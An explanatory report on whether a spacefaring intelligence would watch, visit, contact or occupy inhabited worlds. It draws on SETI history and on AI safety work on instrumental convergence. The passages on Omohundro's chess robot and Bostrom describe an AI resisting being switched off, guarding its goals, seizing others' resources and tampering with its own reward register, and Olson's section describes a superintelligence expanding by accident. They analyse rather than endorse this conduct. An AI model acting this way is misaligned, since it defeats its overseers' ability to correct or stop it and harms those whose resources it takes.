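# Would a rational spacefaring intelligence visit or contact other worlds, or only watch them?

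## The question, the options and the terms

An extraterrestrial intelligence (ETI) is any non-human agent from beyond Earth, biological or artificial, that can build technology and pursue goals. There is no accepted evidence that one exists. Scientists have still argued about how an ETI would behave since at least 1959, partly because anyone who wants to find one has to guess what it is doing. If it sends radio signals, we should look for it with radio telescopes, and if it sends machines, we should search the solar system for them. Both searches will probably fail if it stays at its own star and only watches. Searching for ETIs, by listening for signals or looking for other traces of technology, is called SETI. Deliberately sending messages to possible ETIs is called METI.

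The question is what an extraterrestrial intelligence (ETI) able to cross interstellar space would have reason to do about another inhabited world. It could go there or announce itself, or it might get everything it wants by watching from a distance. Researchers have not even settled whether it would have reason to travel. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the traces that alien technology might leave, still raises the question of why a long-lived civilization would travel between the stars.

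### A ladder of acts

The agent has at least six options, including visiting and watching, listed here roughly in order of how far they intrude on the other world.

| Act | What the agent does | A want that this act can already satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Nothing, even if it could look | Saving its effort for something else |
| Locate | Finds out which worlds have life or technology, then stops | Knowing how common life is |
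| Monitor remotely | Keeps watching from its own system or from deep space, and sends nothing to the other world | Early warning of a rival |
| Station a hidden probe | Puts an object in or near the other planetary system and keeps it quiet | Close detail, including the inhabitants' inventions |
| Make contact | Reveals its existence on purpose, by signal or in person | Conversation, trade |
| Occupy | Takes the world or its surroundings for its own use | Room, raw materials |

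In this report, a visit means placing a physical object, crewed or not, in or near the other world's planetary system. A hidden probe therefore counts as a visit even though it makes no contact, while a radio message counts only as contact.

One might assume that an agent that takes one step on the ladder will sooner or later take the next. Zuckerman (2026), in *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence*, describes roughly this progression. An ETI's space telescopes discover that Earth has life, oceans and continents. It beams signals at us, perhaps for millennia, and hears nothing. Then it must either give up for a million years or send a spacecraft. Zuckerman thinks it would send the spacecraft, based on human nature and history, since we first studied the planets through telescopes and then launched probes as soon as we could.

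But Zuckerman assumes an ETI that wants company. His limits apply only to civilizations doing their technological best to communicate, not to those that are indifferent or hide out of fear. A civilization that doesn't want company could go no further than observing with telescopes. Long (2019), in *A Critical Review on the Assumptions of SETI*, objects to this kind of extrapolation from ourselves. He sees no reason to expect that enquiry, conquest or colonization are universal aims, and he adds that aliens may have no interest in us. Henry Cordova, an amateur astronomer writing on the site Centauri Dreams, suggests that many civilizations may be wary of strangers and only listen, and that one that has already found somebody to talk to may stop looking for more.

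The reasons for visiting and the reasons for making contact differ most clearly in the case of a hidden probe. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (Hippke, 2019) gives a good reason to send one. Living things a metre across reflect so few photons that seeing them from another star would take a receiver the size of a Dyson sphere, a structure enclosing a whole star. A probe could observe them from nearby and secretly send home any technology they had developed, which Hippke considers very valuable. He finds it quite unclear whether talking to them has any positive value, and concludes that some species might explore and never engage (a version of the zoo hypothesis, in which others deliberately leave us alone). The motive for sending the probe doesn't support contact and, if anything, counts against it, because spying works better when the inhabitants don't know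 about it.

*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) lists military scouting as one motive for exploring. It also lists a friendlier one, the historian of astronomy Steven Dick's "Intelligence Principle", the idea that a technical culture tends to increase its knowledge. Neither motive requires making contact.

An agent can reach the top of the ladder without passing through the middle. *The Search for Technosignatures* also describes migrants who leave in "generation ships" while another star is passing close by, because the crossing then takes orders of magnitude less time and energy. Such migrants need somewhere to live, and they might occupy a system without ever having been curious about anyone in it.

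### What "rational" means

All of this depends on what the agent wants. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. Imagine one watcher whose final goal is a complete catalogue of living worlds, and another whose final goal is its own survival. Both may build the same enormous telescope and point it at the same planet, and at first no outside observer could tell them apart. If they find only harmless life such as moss, the second watcher will move on, but the first will keep studying the planet because it still has life to catalogue.

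A rational agent, in the sense used in decision theory, picks whichever of its available acts it expects to serve its goals best, given what it believes. That is a thin notion, much thinner than the everyday one, and it doesn't say whether the goals are kind or curious or even sane by human standards. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends a thesis about artificial minds that explains why the thin notion is the safer one to use. He calls it the orthogonality thesis: with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, then "they are a million years ahead of us, so they must have become benevolent" does not follow. "So they must be fascinated by us" doesn't follow either. (His companion thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that agents with very different final goals would still share some instrumental ones, such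 as survival and resources. It puts some limits on what can be guessed about a stranger.)

Treating a whole civilization as one agent is a simplification. Real civilizations may contain factions, and their aims may change over the centuries. Where either possibility affects an argument, the argument has to include it.

### When a visit pays

Much of the benefit of a visit is knowledge, so choosing between the options requires a way to measure what that knowledge is worth. Decision theorists use the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do by deciding after learning something than by deciding before.

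*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), a paper about decisions in which the effort of thinking reduces the payoff, gives the example of an investor choosing between a bond and a stock. The bond is always worth 1. The stock is worth 3 with probability 2/3 and otherwise loses 4, for an average of 2/3, so without more information she buys the bond and gets 1. If she can find out beforehand how the stock will do, she buys the stock two times in three and gets 3, and otherwise buys the bond and gets 1, for an average of 7/3. The information is therefore worth 7/3 − 1 = 4/3. All of that gain comes from the cases in which the news changes what she buys, so news that wouldn't change her decision is worth nothing to her as an investor, however interesting it is.

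A data source is worth obtaining only if its expected value outweighs what must be given up to obtain it. *The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018) defines the value of a second set of data as the further improvement it brings once the first set is in hand. This matters a great deal for a watcher with good telescopes, because a probe's value is then only the improvement it brings over what the watcher would know anyway.

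Some invented numbers make the difference visible. A watcher fears, with a probability of 10%, that a certain planet will one day produce a rival able to do it 100 units of harm. A defence would prevent the harm and costs 5. With no further information the watcher builds the defence, because doing nothing loses 10 on average. A perfectly reliable probe, reporting in time, would let it build only when it had to, for an average loss of 0.5, so the report is worth 4.5. Suppose now that the telescopes go first and what they show brings the probability down to 1%. The watcher skips the defence and accepts an average loss of 1. A perfect report would cut that to 0.05, and the same probe is now worth 0.95. (It can go the other way. If the telescopes leave the probability at 5%, exactly where the watcher can't decide, the probe is worth 4.75, a little more than before.)

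This sum leaves out two things. First, an agent for whom knowledge is a final goal gains from learning even when what it learns changes no decision, so the cataloguer's sum has to include that gain directly. Second, a probe can act in ways a telescope can't. It can answer a call, mine an asteroid, protect the inhabitants or sabotage them.

Visiting a world also carries a risk that watching it from afar does not, because a visit can change what its inhabitants do. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) spells out the conditions for this result, one of which is that the agent's acts must not change the odds of the states it is uncertain about. Against other players that condition can fail, and more information can then leave the agent worse off. *On the Concept of the Value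 of Information in Competitive Situations* identifies the same difficulty among rivals, since an experiment on nature may alter what competitors do. A telescope does not affect the planet it observes, because it only collects light that left the planet long ago. But someone might find a probe, and then arm themselves, hide, or work out where it came from.

So the rule is this. A visit pays if

*K* + *P* > *C* + *R*

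where *K* is the value of what the visit teaches beyond remote monitoring, *P* is the value of the added power to act, *C* is the cost, and *R* is the risk of exposure, meaning the chance of discovery multiplied by the harm that would follow. The agent measures all four by its own goals. Two perfectly rational agents with the same telescope and the same rocket can therefore reach opposite answers about the same planet.

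### A watcher 100 light-years away

The terms in that rule are vague without a distance, so we can place a watcher 100 light-years from a planet with life. Bracewell (1960), in *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, guessed that the nearest society more advanced than ours lay beyond about that distance, with roughly a thousand suitable stars within it. Zuckerman also uses 100 light-years in his calculations about spacecraft.

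Light from the planet takes 100 years to arrive, so the watcher sees it as it was a century ago. A question and an immediate answer would take 200 years. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light needs 1,000 years to get there, and its first report takes another 100 to come back. (That speed is optimistic but plausible. Hippke treats it as about the most that a craft carrying its own fuel could manage without antimatter.) By the time the probe arrives, the planet will have had 1,100 years to change since the picture on which the watcher based the launch, which is longer than people on Earth have had telescopes.

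A probe that detects something alarming and requests instructions will wait 200 years for a reply. The watcher must either let the probe act without instructions or lose much of *P*.

The delay mostly rules out visits for an agent whose decisions come due within a few centuries, because the report arrives after the choice. Zuckerman argues that a really old civilization would hardly notice the delay. He assumes a slower craft, at 1% of light speed, which would take 10,000 years to make the same trip. That is one part in 100,000 of the life of a civilization that lasts a billion years, equivalent to about a third of a day for a person who lives to 100. His arithmetic is right, but a civilization's lifetime may be the wrong measure, because the individuals in it, and the plans they care about, can come and go thousands of times in that span. The rule requires an agent that will still have a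 use for the answer when it comes.

### From signals to settlers

The early papers on the subject each assumed a different option for the aliens, usually with little discussion of why they would choose it.

Cocconi and Morrison (1959), in *Searching for Interstellar Communications*, started with contact by signal. They supposed that near some Sun-like star there were civilizations far older than ours, which had long expected science to develop here, had set up a channel that we would one day discover, and were waiting for us to reply. They reasoned that senders who want beginners to find them would choose a frequency that any beginner knows, and that the obvious one was 1,420 megahertz, at which hydrogen naturally emits radio waves. This reasoning depends on the senders wanting to be heard, which Cocconi and Morrison assume without argument.

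In his reply eight months later, Bracewell compared the effort of transmitting signals with that of sending probes. If the nearest advanced society had a thousand candidate stars to consider, he thought it unlikely to run a thousand powerful transmitters for years, especially toward a planet that had been silent for almost all of its history. It could instead send a modest probe to each star, to orbit at a comfortable distance, run on starlight and carry a radio. A transmitter in our solar system would also reach us with a stronger signal than one in its makers' own system, and would not depend on our picking the right star and wavelength.

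He saw that such probes might do different jobs. The first ones might only listen for radio signals and report back, which is the hidden probe on the ladder. Or even the first could carry a computer and a large store of information, so that it could converse with us from nearby. An exchange would then take seconds or minutes instead of 200 years. He suggested that such a probe might begin by repeating our own broadcasts back to us, and that one might already be here.

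Bracewell also wondered whether old civilizations would bother with young ones, and left the question open. They might have already satisfied their curiosity by digging through ruins closer to home, which would make *K* small in the rule. Or the chance of catching a technology near its peak might be a strong incentive to come, which would make *K* large.

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, considered the most ambitious option, colonization. He started from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. If there were others in the Galaxy, he argued, they would eventually have achieved space travel and would have explored and colonized it, as we explored and colonized the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist. The argument is forceful because colonization would take so little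 of the Galaxy's roughly 10-billion-year age. Settlers advancing at a tenth of light speed, with no pause between voyages, would cross most of the Galaxy within 650,000 years, and pauses as long as the voyages themselves would roughly double that time.

Hart sorted the rival explanations into four groups: that space travel is infeasible, that the aliens chose not to come, that they have not had time, and that they came but are not here now. The second group concerns motive, and his answer to it is hard to dismiss. The inhabitants of one world might prefer contemplation to travel, but that preference would have to last for hundreds of thousands of years and be shared by every other world. A reason that applied to 90% of civilizations would not explain why the rest stayed away. Fact A concerns only occupation, though. It does not rule out visitors who came in the past and left, as Hart allowed,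 or a civilization that only watches from home and so leaves no trace here.

Tipler (1980) replaced the settlers with machines. In a passage quoted by Gray in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016), he writes that a self-copying constructor of roughly human intelligence could explore or colonize the Galaxy in under 300 million years, using the rockets of the time. This weakens any explanation that relies on the difficulty or expense of the trip. The argument still requires someone to want to send the machines. In a later restatement, *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), Tipler openly assumes that an intelligent species will inevitably expand off its planet and, once it begins, never stop.

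The Fermi paradox is the conflict between arguments like these, which imply that other civilizations should have reached or signalled us by now, and the absence of accepted evidence that any has. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. Gray shows that the phrase "Fermi paradox" first appeared in print in 1977, in connection with Hart, and he denies that there is a paradox at all. The argument assumes that interstellar travel is feasible, that settlers would fill the Galaxy quickly, that Earth would be among the worlds they took, and that they would stay for millions or billions of years. Any of these assumptions could be false. Milan Ćirković replied in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016) that the history of a name has no bearing on whether the problem is real. Gray seems right that the name is historically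 inaccurate and the assumptions are unproven, and Ćirković seems right that the absence of evidence still needs an explanation.

Fermi's apparent view bears more directly on visiting than the argument named after him does. Herbert York, who was at the lunch, remembered Fermi offering three possible reasons why nobody had come: interstellar flight is impossible, technological civilizations don't last long enough to manage it, or they always judge it not worth the effort. In the third case, *K* + *P* is less than *C* + *R* for every civilization that does the calculation. Hart's objection applies to "always", because the calculation would have to come out the same way for agents that may want completely different things.

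## What almost any goal gives reason to do

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis could strengthen Hart's argument. If going to other stars helps with nearly any final goal, almost every civilization able to go has a reason to, whatever its culture. The thesis comes from work on artificial intelligence, but most of the argument for it applies to any agent that is good at pursuing its goals.

### The argument, starting from a chess robot

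In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argues that an AI with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk based on that paper, he imagines a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He assumes only that it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal.

A more efficient algorithm would help the robot in every later game, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. But a mistake could change its goal, and it would then spend the rest of its existence on something other than chess. So it has reason to study itself first and work out exactly what its goal is. It also has reason to remove inconsistencies in its preferences. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who could therefore drive in circles forever without ending up anywhere better by their own standards.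 He relies on a theorem from economics that an agent nobody can exploit through such inconsistencies behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility, which is the average of some numerical score over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

If the chess robot came to want something else, it would play less chess, so it protects its goal. It can't play if someone switches it off, so it tries to prevent that. Space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) help with almost any project, so it tries to get more of them. Unless its goal includes some concern for others, it has no objection in principle to taking these resources from them.

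Bostrom made this into a general thesis. He calls an instrumental goal convergent if reaching it would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and he infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such goals. His list is survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology, and resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because an agent can have reason to do something without feeling an urge to do it, such as filling out a tax return. He also thinks survival is less basic than it looks. A software agent can copy itself or switch bodies, so it mainly cares that something with its goals carries on.

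### What each goal implies for other worlds

Take the watcher 100 light-years from a planet with life, and assume nothing about its final goal.

An intelligence that wants to survive has reason to look for dangers, which it can do from home. It also has reason not to keep everything in one place, where a single disaster could end all its plans. A backup has to be somewhere else, but any quiet system will do, and an inhabited one is a poor choice because the inhabitants may interfere.

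A watcher that wants to preserve its goals has reason mostly to stay at home. A settlement 100 light-years away would be as hard to direct as a distant probe, and if the settlers' aims drifted, the watcher would have created a rival that shared its technology. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), however, think in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that colonies could remain bound by decisions made before launch even after losing touch, especially if those decisions are self-enforcing. That seems most plausible for an engineered agent that can fix the goals of its copies.

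Bostrom expects most agents to value many kinds of information, but only where it is useful. He compares agents that can do without information to the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, attaches permanently and then digests part of its own brain. A watcher with no plans beyond its own system could reasonably stop doing astronomy once it was confident that nothing nearby could threaten it.

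Wanting resources does give an agent reason to travel, because it can't use distant matter just by observing it. But an agent that wants matter and energy has no particular reason to start with the inhabited planet. Many of Bracewell's thousand candidate stars are closer. Their planets are just as good as raw material and probably have no inhabitants who would object. The agent would therefore expand in every direction and reach the inhabited planet when its frontier got that far.

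"Expansion" covers at least three activities with different motives. An agent explores to get information and can stop once it has it. Acquiring matter and energy can go on indefinitely, but life is either irrelevant to this or a nuisance. The third activity, removing rivals, is the only one of these that gives an agent a reason to single out an inhabited world.

| Instrumental goal | What information from a distance can do | What needs presence |
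|---|---|---|
| Survival | Warn of dangers | Backups, in any safe system |
| Keeping final goals | Little | Supervising one's own settlements |
| Better knowledge | Answer any question that light or radio from the planet can settle | Answering the rest |
| Better technology | Pick up designs that the inhabitants broadcast | Examining devices that they don't |
| Matter and energy | Show which systems are worth taking | Taking them |
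| Removing rivals | Find them and judge how dangerous they are | Stopping them, at least with a weapon that makes the trip |

Bostrom thinks that even an agent that only wants to calculate the digits of pi would, in many situations, have reason to eliminate potential threats. But Sandberg and colleagues note that when the defenders are strong or transporting weapons is inefficient, it may be rational to ignore a small new civilization, or to prevent it from ever appearing. Prevention would mean arriving before there was anyone to fight, so a watcher with this motive might care more about planets with simple life than about planets whose inhabitants use radio.

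### The accident argument

Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, argues that expansion could begin by accident even if most civilizations don't want to expand. Suppose advanced species tend to be monks who have given up all worldly gain. One of them might still build a superintelligence without designing its goals carefully enough. If such a machine tends by default to acquire resources, it will expand. Olson suggests that such accidents could be one of the largest observable phenomena in the universe.

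The argument is stronger the more civilizations there are. If there are 1,000 modest civilizations, and each independently has a 1% chance of such an accident, the chance that none of them has one is about 0.004%. These numbers are invented, and a careful species might have a risk far below 1%. But Olson's argument needs only one civilization to make a mistake, so it doesn't depend on Hart's assumption that some civilization would want to colonize.

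Only some design mistakes would produce a machine that leaves its home star. Omohundro describes a badly designed chess robot whose goal refers to the internal register where it counts its wins. That robot could stop playing chess and keep increasing the number, like a rat that presses a lever wired to its pleasure centre. Such a machine might stay at its home star, although it would still have a reason to protect the register, and perhaps to build a bigger one. The makers or their neighbours might also stop the machine before it escaped.

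Most of Olson's paper is about what happens when two expanding civilizations meet, and it shows why an early start matters. He assumes that both spread at the same constant speed and that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. By the time the later civilization sees the earlier one begin to expand, the frontier has covered a fraction of the distance between them equal to its speed divided by the speed of light. At 90% of light speed, it has covered 90% of the distance.

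Suppose a rival starts 100 light-years from an intelligence that only watches, and spreads toward it at a tenth of light speed. The rival arrives after 1,000 years. The watcher sees it start after 100 years, so it has 900 years to prepare. If the rival spreads at 90% of light speed, the watcher has only about 11 years. Remote monitoring therefore gives ample warning of slow rivals but little warning of fast ones, so an agent that thinks fast rivals are possible has some reason to claim territory before it sees any.

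### Are more resources worth fetching?

An agent that would benefit from more resources should go and get them only if they would help enough to justify what it would have to give up.

Suppose an agent's utility is

*U* = *R*/(*R* + 0.01)

where *R* is the number of planetary systems it controls. Its home system alone gives it 1/1.01, or 0.990, and no amount of resources could take it all the way to 1. A hundred more systems would add 0.0098. For another agent, whose utility is simply *R*, the same hundred systems would raise the total 101-fold.

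The two agents should also accept very different risks. Suppose that expanding might provoke a stronger neighbour into destroying everything the agent has, leaving it with a utility of 0. The first agent should stay at home if the chance of that is above about 1%, while the second should go even if the chance is 98%. In the previous section's rule, *K* + *P* > *C* + *R*, where *R* is the risk of exposure, extra resources count towards *P*, the value of added power. For the first agent, the value of those resources can never reach 0.01, however many systems are available.

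Bostrom replies that an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them and then use extra resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent keeps acquiring resources as long as it gives up nothing to get them and has nothing better to do. Similarly, an agent that cares only about its home planet could use the rest of the cosmos to build defences for it. Bostrom thinks the agent would give up little, since one self-replicating probe could start the colonization of a large part of the observable universe, assuming no other intelligent life lives there. But his reply works only if the agent gives up and risks almost nothing, and even a probe that takes few resources to launch might lead somebody back to its sender.

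Safety is a better reason than wealth for an easily satisfied agent to leave home. If its home system has a 5% chance of destruction over some long period, its expected utility is 0.95 × 0.990 = 0.941. Settling one more system with an independent risk of the same size raises that to 0.992. This gain of 0.051 is about five times what a hundred extra systems added when home was safe. All further systems together can add less than 0.008. So this agent has a good reason to travel but none to fill the Galaxy, and it would probably choose an empty system nearby.

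Delay also reduces what a distant system is worth. If the watcher discounts future benefits by 0.1% a year, a payoff at the end of the 1,000-year trip to the planet keeps 37% of its value. At 1% a year it keeps about 0.005%, so the payoff would have to be worth about 21,000 times the resources used for the launch to justify going. A whole planetary system might be worth that much to an agent that always wants more, but the easily satisfied agent would not launch.

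Sandberg and colleagues expect advanced civilizations to have low discount rates. One reason to discount the future is that you might not be there to enjoy it, and a mature civilization may have dealt with most of the dangers that could kill it. If it can hibernate or slow down its thinking, it will hardly experience the wait. There may also be a selection effect, since impatient civilizations don't start projects that take thousands of years. (This would make any visitors we met likely to be patient, but it doesn't make patience common.)

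Even an impatient agent could reach the planet in short hops. Neighbouring stars in our part of the Galaxy are a few light-years apart, and a hop of 5 light-years takes 50 years at a tenth of light speed. Discounted at 1% a year, a payoff 50 years away keeps 61% of its value. If every new settlement finds the next hop worthwhile, the settlers arrive after 20 hops without anyone making a 1,000-year investment. Bostrom makes the related point that discounting shrinks the value of the resources a far-future launch would use by the same factor as its payoff. Discounting can therefore prevent the first launch, but if an agent found that launch worthwhile, the passage of time alone doesn't give it a reason to stop.

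### Take now, use later

An agent might also want resources but be in no hurry to use them. Sandberg and colleagues propose that most old civilizations are aestivating, which means sleeping through a hot season. On this view, they have already claimed their territory and are waiting for the universe to cool down.

A civilization needs resources whether it values actions or states of the world, such as happy minds or stored knowledge. The amount of information it can process and store can therefore serve as a rough measure of how much value it can create, whatever it values.

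They then divide goals by whether the parts of a civilization need to stay in contact with one another. The expansion of the universe will eventually separate distant groups of galaxies for good. A civilization that values knowledge shared among all its parts therefore has much less reason to expand far beyond its own supercluster, the large group of galaxies around its home galaxy. If it values the happiness or beauty of local beings, distant territory is still worth having. Both kinds of goal can include a planet 100 light-years away, which is close enough for slow communication.

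The reason for waiting comes from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Many steps in a computation can in principle avoid this cost, but correcting errors and clearing memory can't. At half the temperature, a joule pays for twice as many erasures. The background radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years, by Sandberg and colleagues' calculation, the universe will reach a minimum temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. The same energy would then pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures.

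This makes waiting far more valuable than expanding. By their figures, a civilization spreading at 99% of light speed could reach about 70,000 times as much mass as a single supercluster contains, which is tiny next to the 10³⁰ gain from waiting. A civilization that always wants more should still expand before it waits, because rivals could take the matter and cosmic expansion will carry much of it out of reach. It would then leave machines to guard its territory while it slept. These machines might also stop younger civilizations from launching self-replicating probes. In that case, an inhabited planet would have machines nearby that did nothing until its inhabitants tried to expand. Sandberg and colleagues also accept that a civilization with limited wants could wait at home without expanding. They think such civilizations might be common, but consider the strategy risky if more expansive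 ones are around.

The physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel and the economist Robin Hanson disputed the physics in a comment published in 2019. The advantage of waiting depends on the computer having to dump its waste entropy, or disorder, into the background radiation. But today's universe contains huge reservoirs of matter that are far from maximum disorder. A computer can transfer its entropy to them instead at any time, one bit for each bit it erases, and waiting for a colder sky doesn't improve that rate. Sandberg and colleagues had noticed that erasure could use up something other than energy, such as the order in a collection of particle spins, but they presumed that creating this order would take work unless nature supplied it. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel in effect argue that nature already supplies such a resource in these reservoirs.

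This criticism seems to remove the 10³⁰ gain as a reason to wait. A civilization would still have reasons to claim matter early, because those depend on rivals and cosmic expansion, not on temperature. But if it gained nothing by waiting, it would presumably start using what it had claimed, which would make it harder to explain why we don't notice it.

### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

Philosophers have disputed an earlier step, from "this would be useful to have" to "agents will pursue it". Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Whether to pursue something depends on its drawbacks, the chances of success and the alternatives. We can't assume the drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence, because what counts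 as a drawback depends on what the agent wants, and we have assumed that we don't know that.

Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires. For any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. In more complicated decisions, Gallow finds that she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires, and acts that give her more choices later. To see why she tends to keep her choices open, suppose there is a different prize on each of five days, and each day she can take that day's prize or wait for the next. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she should take the first one only one time in five.

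A preference for further choices isn't the same as wanting to survive. In another of his examples, Sia can play Russian roulette or choose a safe option that ends the game. If she plays and lives, she gets the same choice again, so the preference makes her more likely to play.

For the watcher, these tendencies conflict. A probe near the planet would give it more choices later, but sending one leaves a great deal to chance because the first results take 1,100 years to come back. Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources, which would seriously weaken the case for expansion if his models settled the matter. They probably don't, because resources are supposed to help when an agent can gather them now and use them for its goals later, and most of the decisions he models don't give Sia that chance.

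In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that resources and power would be useful, and asks how far an agent would go to get them. He distinguishes three claims. The first, Goal Realization, is that some things would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. The third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that these agents would pursue them to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad thinks the usual arguments don't establish the third claim. An agent may have other goals that limit what it will do for resources. For example, Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

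Most civilizations could likewise want more matter without wanting to take it from someone. That makes occupying an inhabited world much less likely than expanding into empty ones, at least for agents with several goals, as evolved species presumably have. This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent with a single simple goal, which is what Olson's accident would produce. Thorstad doubts that advanced systems would end up with such a goal. He thinks systems trained on enormous amounts of human text are unlikely to misunderstand their instructions so badly, and he reports that when he asked a chatbot whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and explained why. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a much more capable agent would act, and Olson's argument holds even if such failures are rare.

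*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is probably the most useful reply to the critics. It answers Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad. Tarsney also draws an agent's final goals at random, but he models its decisions as a tree of choices and chance events, in which each choice affects what the agent can still bring about later. He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank every set of options an agent might face. In many situations, we can't say which option an agent would choose for the sake of power unless we know something about what it wants.

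Visiting an inhabited world looks like one of those situations. A watcher that sends a probe can act quickly at the planet, but it may permanently lose the secrecy it could have kept by staying at home. An agent that mainly wants safety from stronger neighbours gets more power from staying hidden, while one that wants to control what happens on the planet gets more from being there.

Tarsney thinks that convergence predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Bostrom's prediction of unlimited colonization is about such an agent, with no significant rivals. He warns that when agents are unsure whether they have powerful rivals, strategic considerations complicate their reasons in ways we don't yet fully understand. Finding life on one planet gives a watcher more reason to suspect that there are others like itself.

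## Evolved and engineered motives for exploration and conquest

A mind's history may hint at what it wants. The ancestors of an evolved intelligence had to find food, avoid disease and compete for mates, and it may have kept the habits that helped them. An engineered intelligence starts with whatever goals its makers gave it, intentionally or not. Some of these motives would send a civilization to other inhabited worlds and others would keep it away, so whether it visits depends partly on which motives last until it can make the trip.

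### What evolution might leave behind

Todd and Miller (2017), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, start from problems that living things would face almost anywhere, such as finding scattered food. They then assume that evolution mostly reuses existing mechanisms. A mechanism that first guided an animal around its habitat is copied and modified for social life, and later for abstract thought, but keeps traces of its original function. If so, aliens may search for ideas much as their ancestors searched for food.

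Food on Earth comes in patches, and Todd and Miller expect the same elsewhere, partly because plants and animals reproduce near where they already live. According to the marginal value theorem, a result from biology, a foraging animal should leave a patch when it yields less per hour than the animal could average across the whole environment, including travel time. If the total harvest from a patch grows with the square root of the time spent there, the best stay is exactly as long as the trip to the next patch.

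The evidence for reuse comes mostly from humans. People asked to name as many animals as they can list the big cats, then jump to pets, much as a bee finishes one clump of flowers before flying to another. In another experiment, people who stayed longer in each patch during a spatial foraging task also stayed longer in each patch of memory during a word puzzle. Moving around in memory may take almost no effort. If so, the habit of searching it patch by patch looks left over from moving around on the ground.

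These habits don't necessarily push anyone towards the stars. Foragers stay in a patch as long as it is worthwhile, and a star like the Sun shines steadily for billions of years, so a civilization with stable needs could live on it without its patch running out. But a civilization that has studied its own system for a million years will find less and less that is new there. An evolved species therefore seems more likely to travel 100 light-years to a living planet out of curiosity than out of hunger. That curiosity could also fade quickly. Todd and Miller warn that we might bore advanced aliens, who may already understand art, music and stories as ways of attracting mates and friends, with largely predictable themes.

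Hippke also relies on evolution when he assumes that a relevant fraction of civilizations wants to explore. He notes that most animals are curious and that scarcity drives living things to look for new places to live. He adds that exploration has a clear evolutionary benefit, and stealthy exploration an even greater one. But exploration rewarded those animals within their own lifetimes, or rewarded their offspring. A probe that reports after 1,100 years rewards neither the explorers nor their offspring, unless the explorers live extraordinarily long or care about distant descendants.

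An evolved species might also want the planet itself. Organisms with a chemistry like ours could use it for more than raw matter, and Todd and Miller point out that habitable planets with water, oxygen and organic molecules may be rare and therefore worth taking. An alien forager might treat one such planet as a sign of more nearby. Machines don't need breathable air, so this motive for conquest applies only to biological species, or to machines that still work for their biological makers.

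Disgust would work against both curiosity and conquest. Todd and Miller argue that parasites evolve wherever life does, so intelligent aliens have probably evolved some aversion to sources of infection. Humans extend that aversion to sexual and moral matters, and Todd and Miller propose that disgust also protects us from bad ideas. A species like this might find a living planet fascinating but still not want to touch it, so it would have reason to prefer telescopes or a probe that never lands.

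Their third adaptation is signalling. A peacock's tail is a convincing sign of strength because a weak bird couldn't grow one, and Todd and Miller think intelligence is most likely to emerge in species that choose mates partly for displays of cleverness. They suspect that some people who want to send messages to aliens are really showing off to other people. An interstellar expedition would work even better as a display because it is very hard to fake, and it could bring its organizers prestige at home even if it found nothing of interest.

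Exopsychology, the study of alien minds, has no alien minds to observe, but researchers can still infer what any builder of starships must have been able to do. The builder's ancestors had to survive and learn to reshape their surroundings, and they probably had to cooperate and pass on skills. These inferences rest on what building a starship requires, so they don't depend on the builders being like us. But they concern only abilities, and a species may be able to travel without wanting to. Even among humans, some people are far keener to explore than others. Human colonization, which Hart used as a model, shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

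The three adaptations are not equally well supported. Patchy resources and parasites should exist on almost any world with life. The conclusions about prestige also depend on sexual reproduction and choosy mates, which Todd and Miller think likely for theoretical reasons. All their evidence comes from life on Earth, which is a single evolutionary tree.

### Who ends up holding the territory

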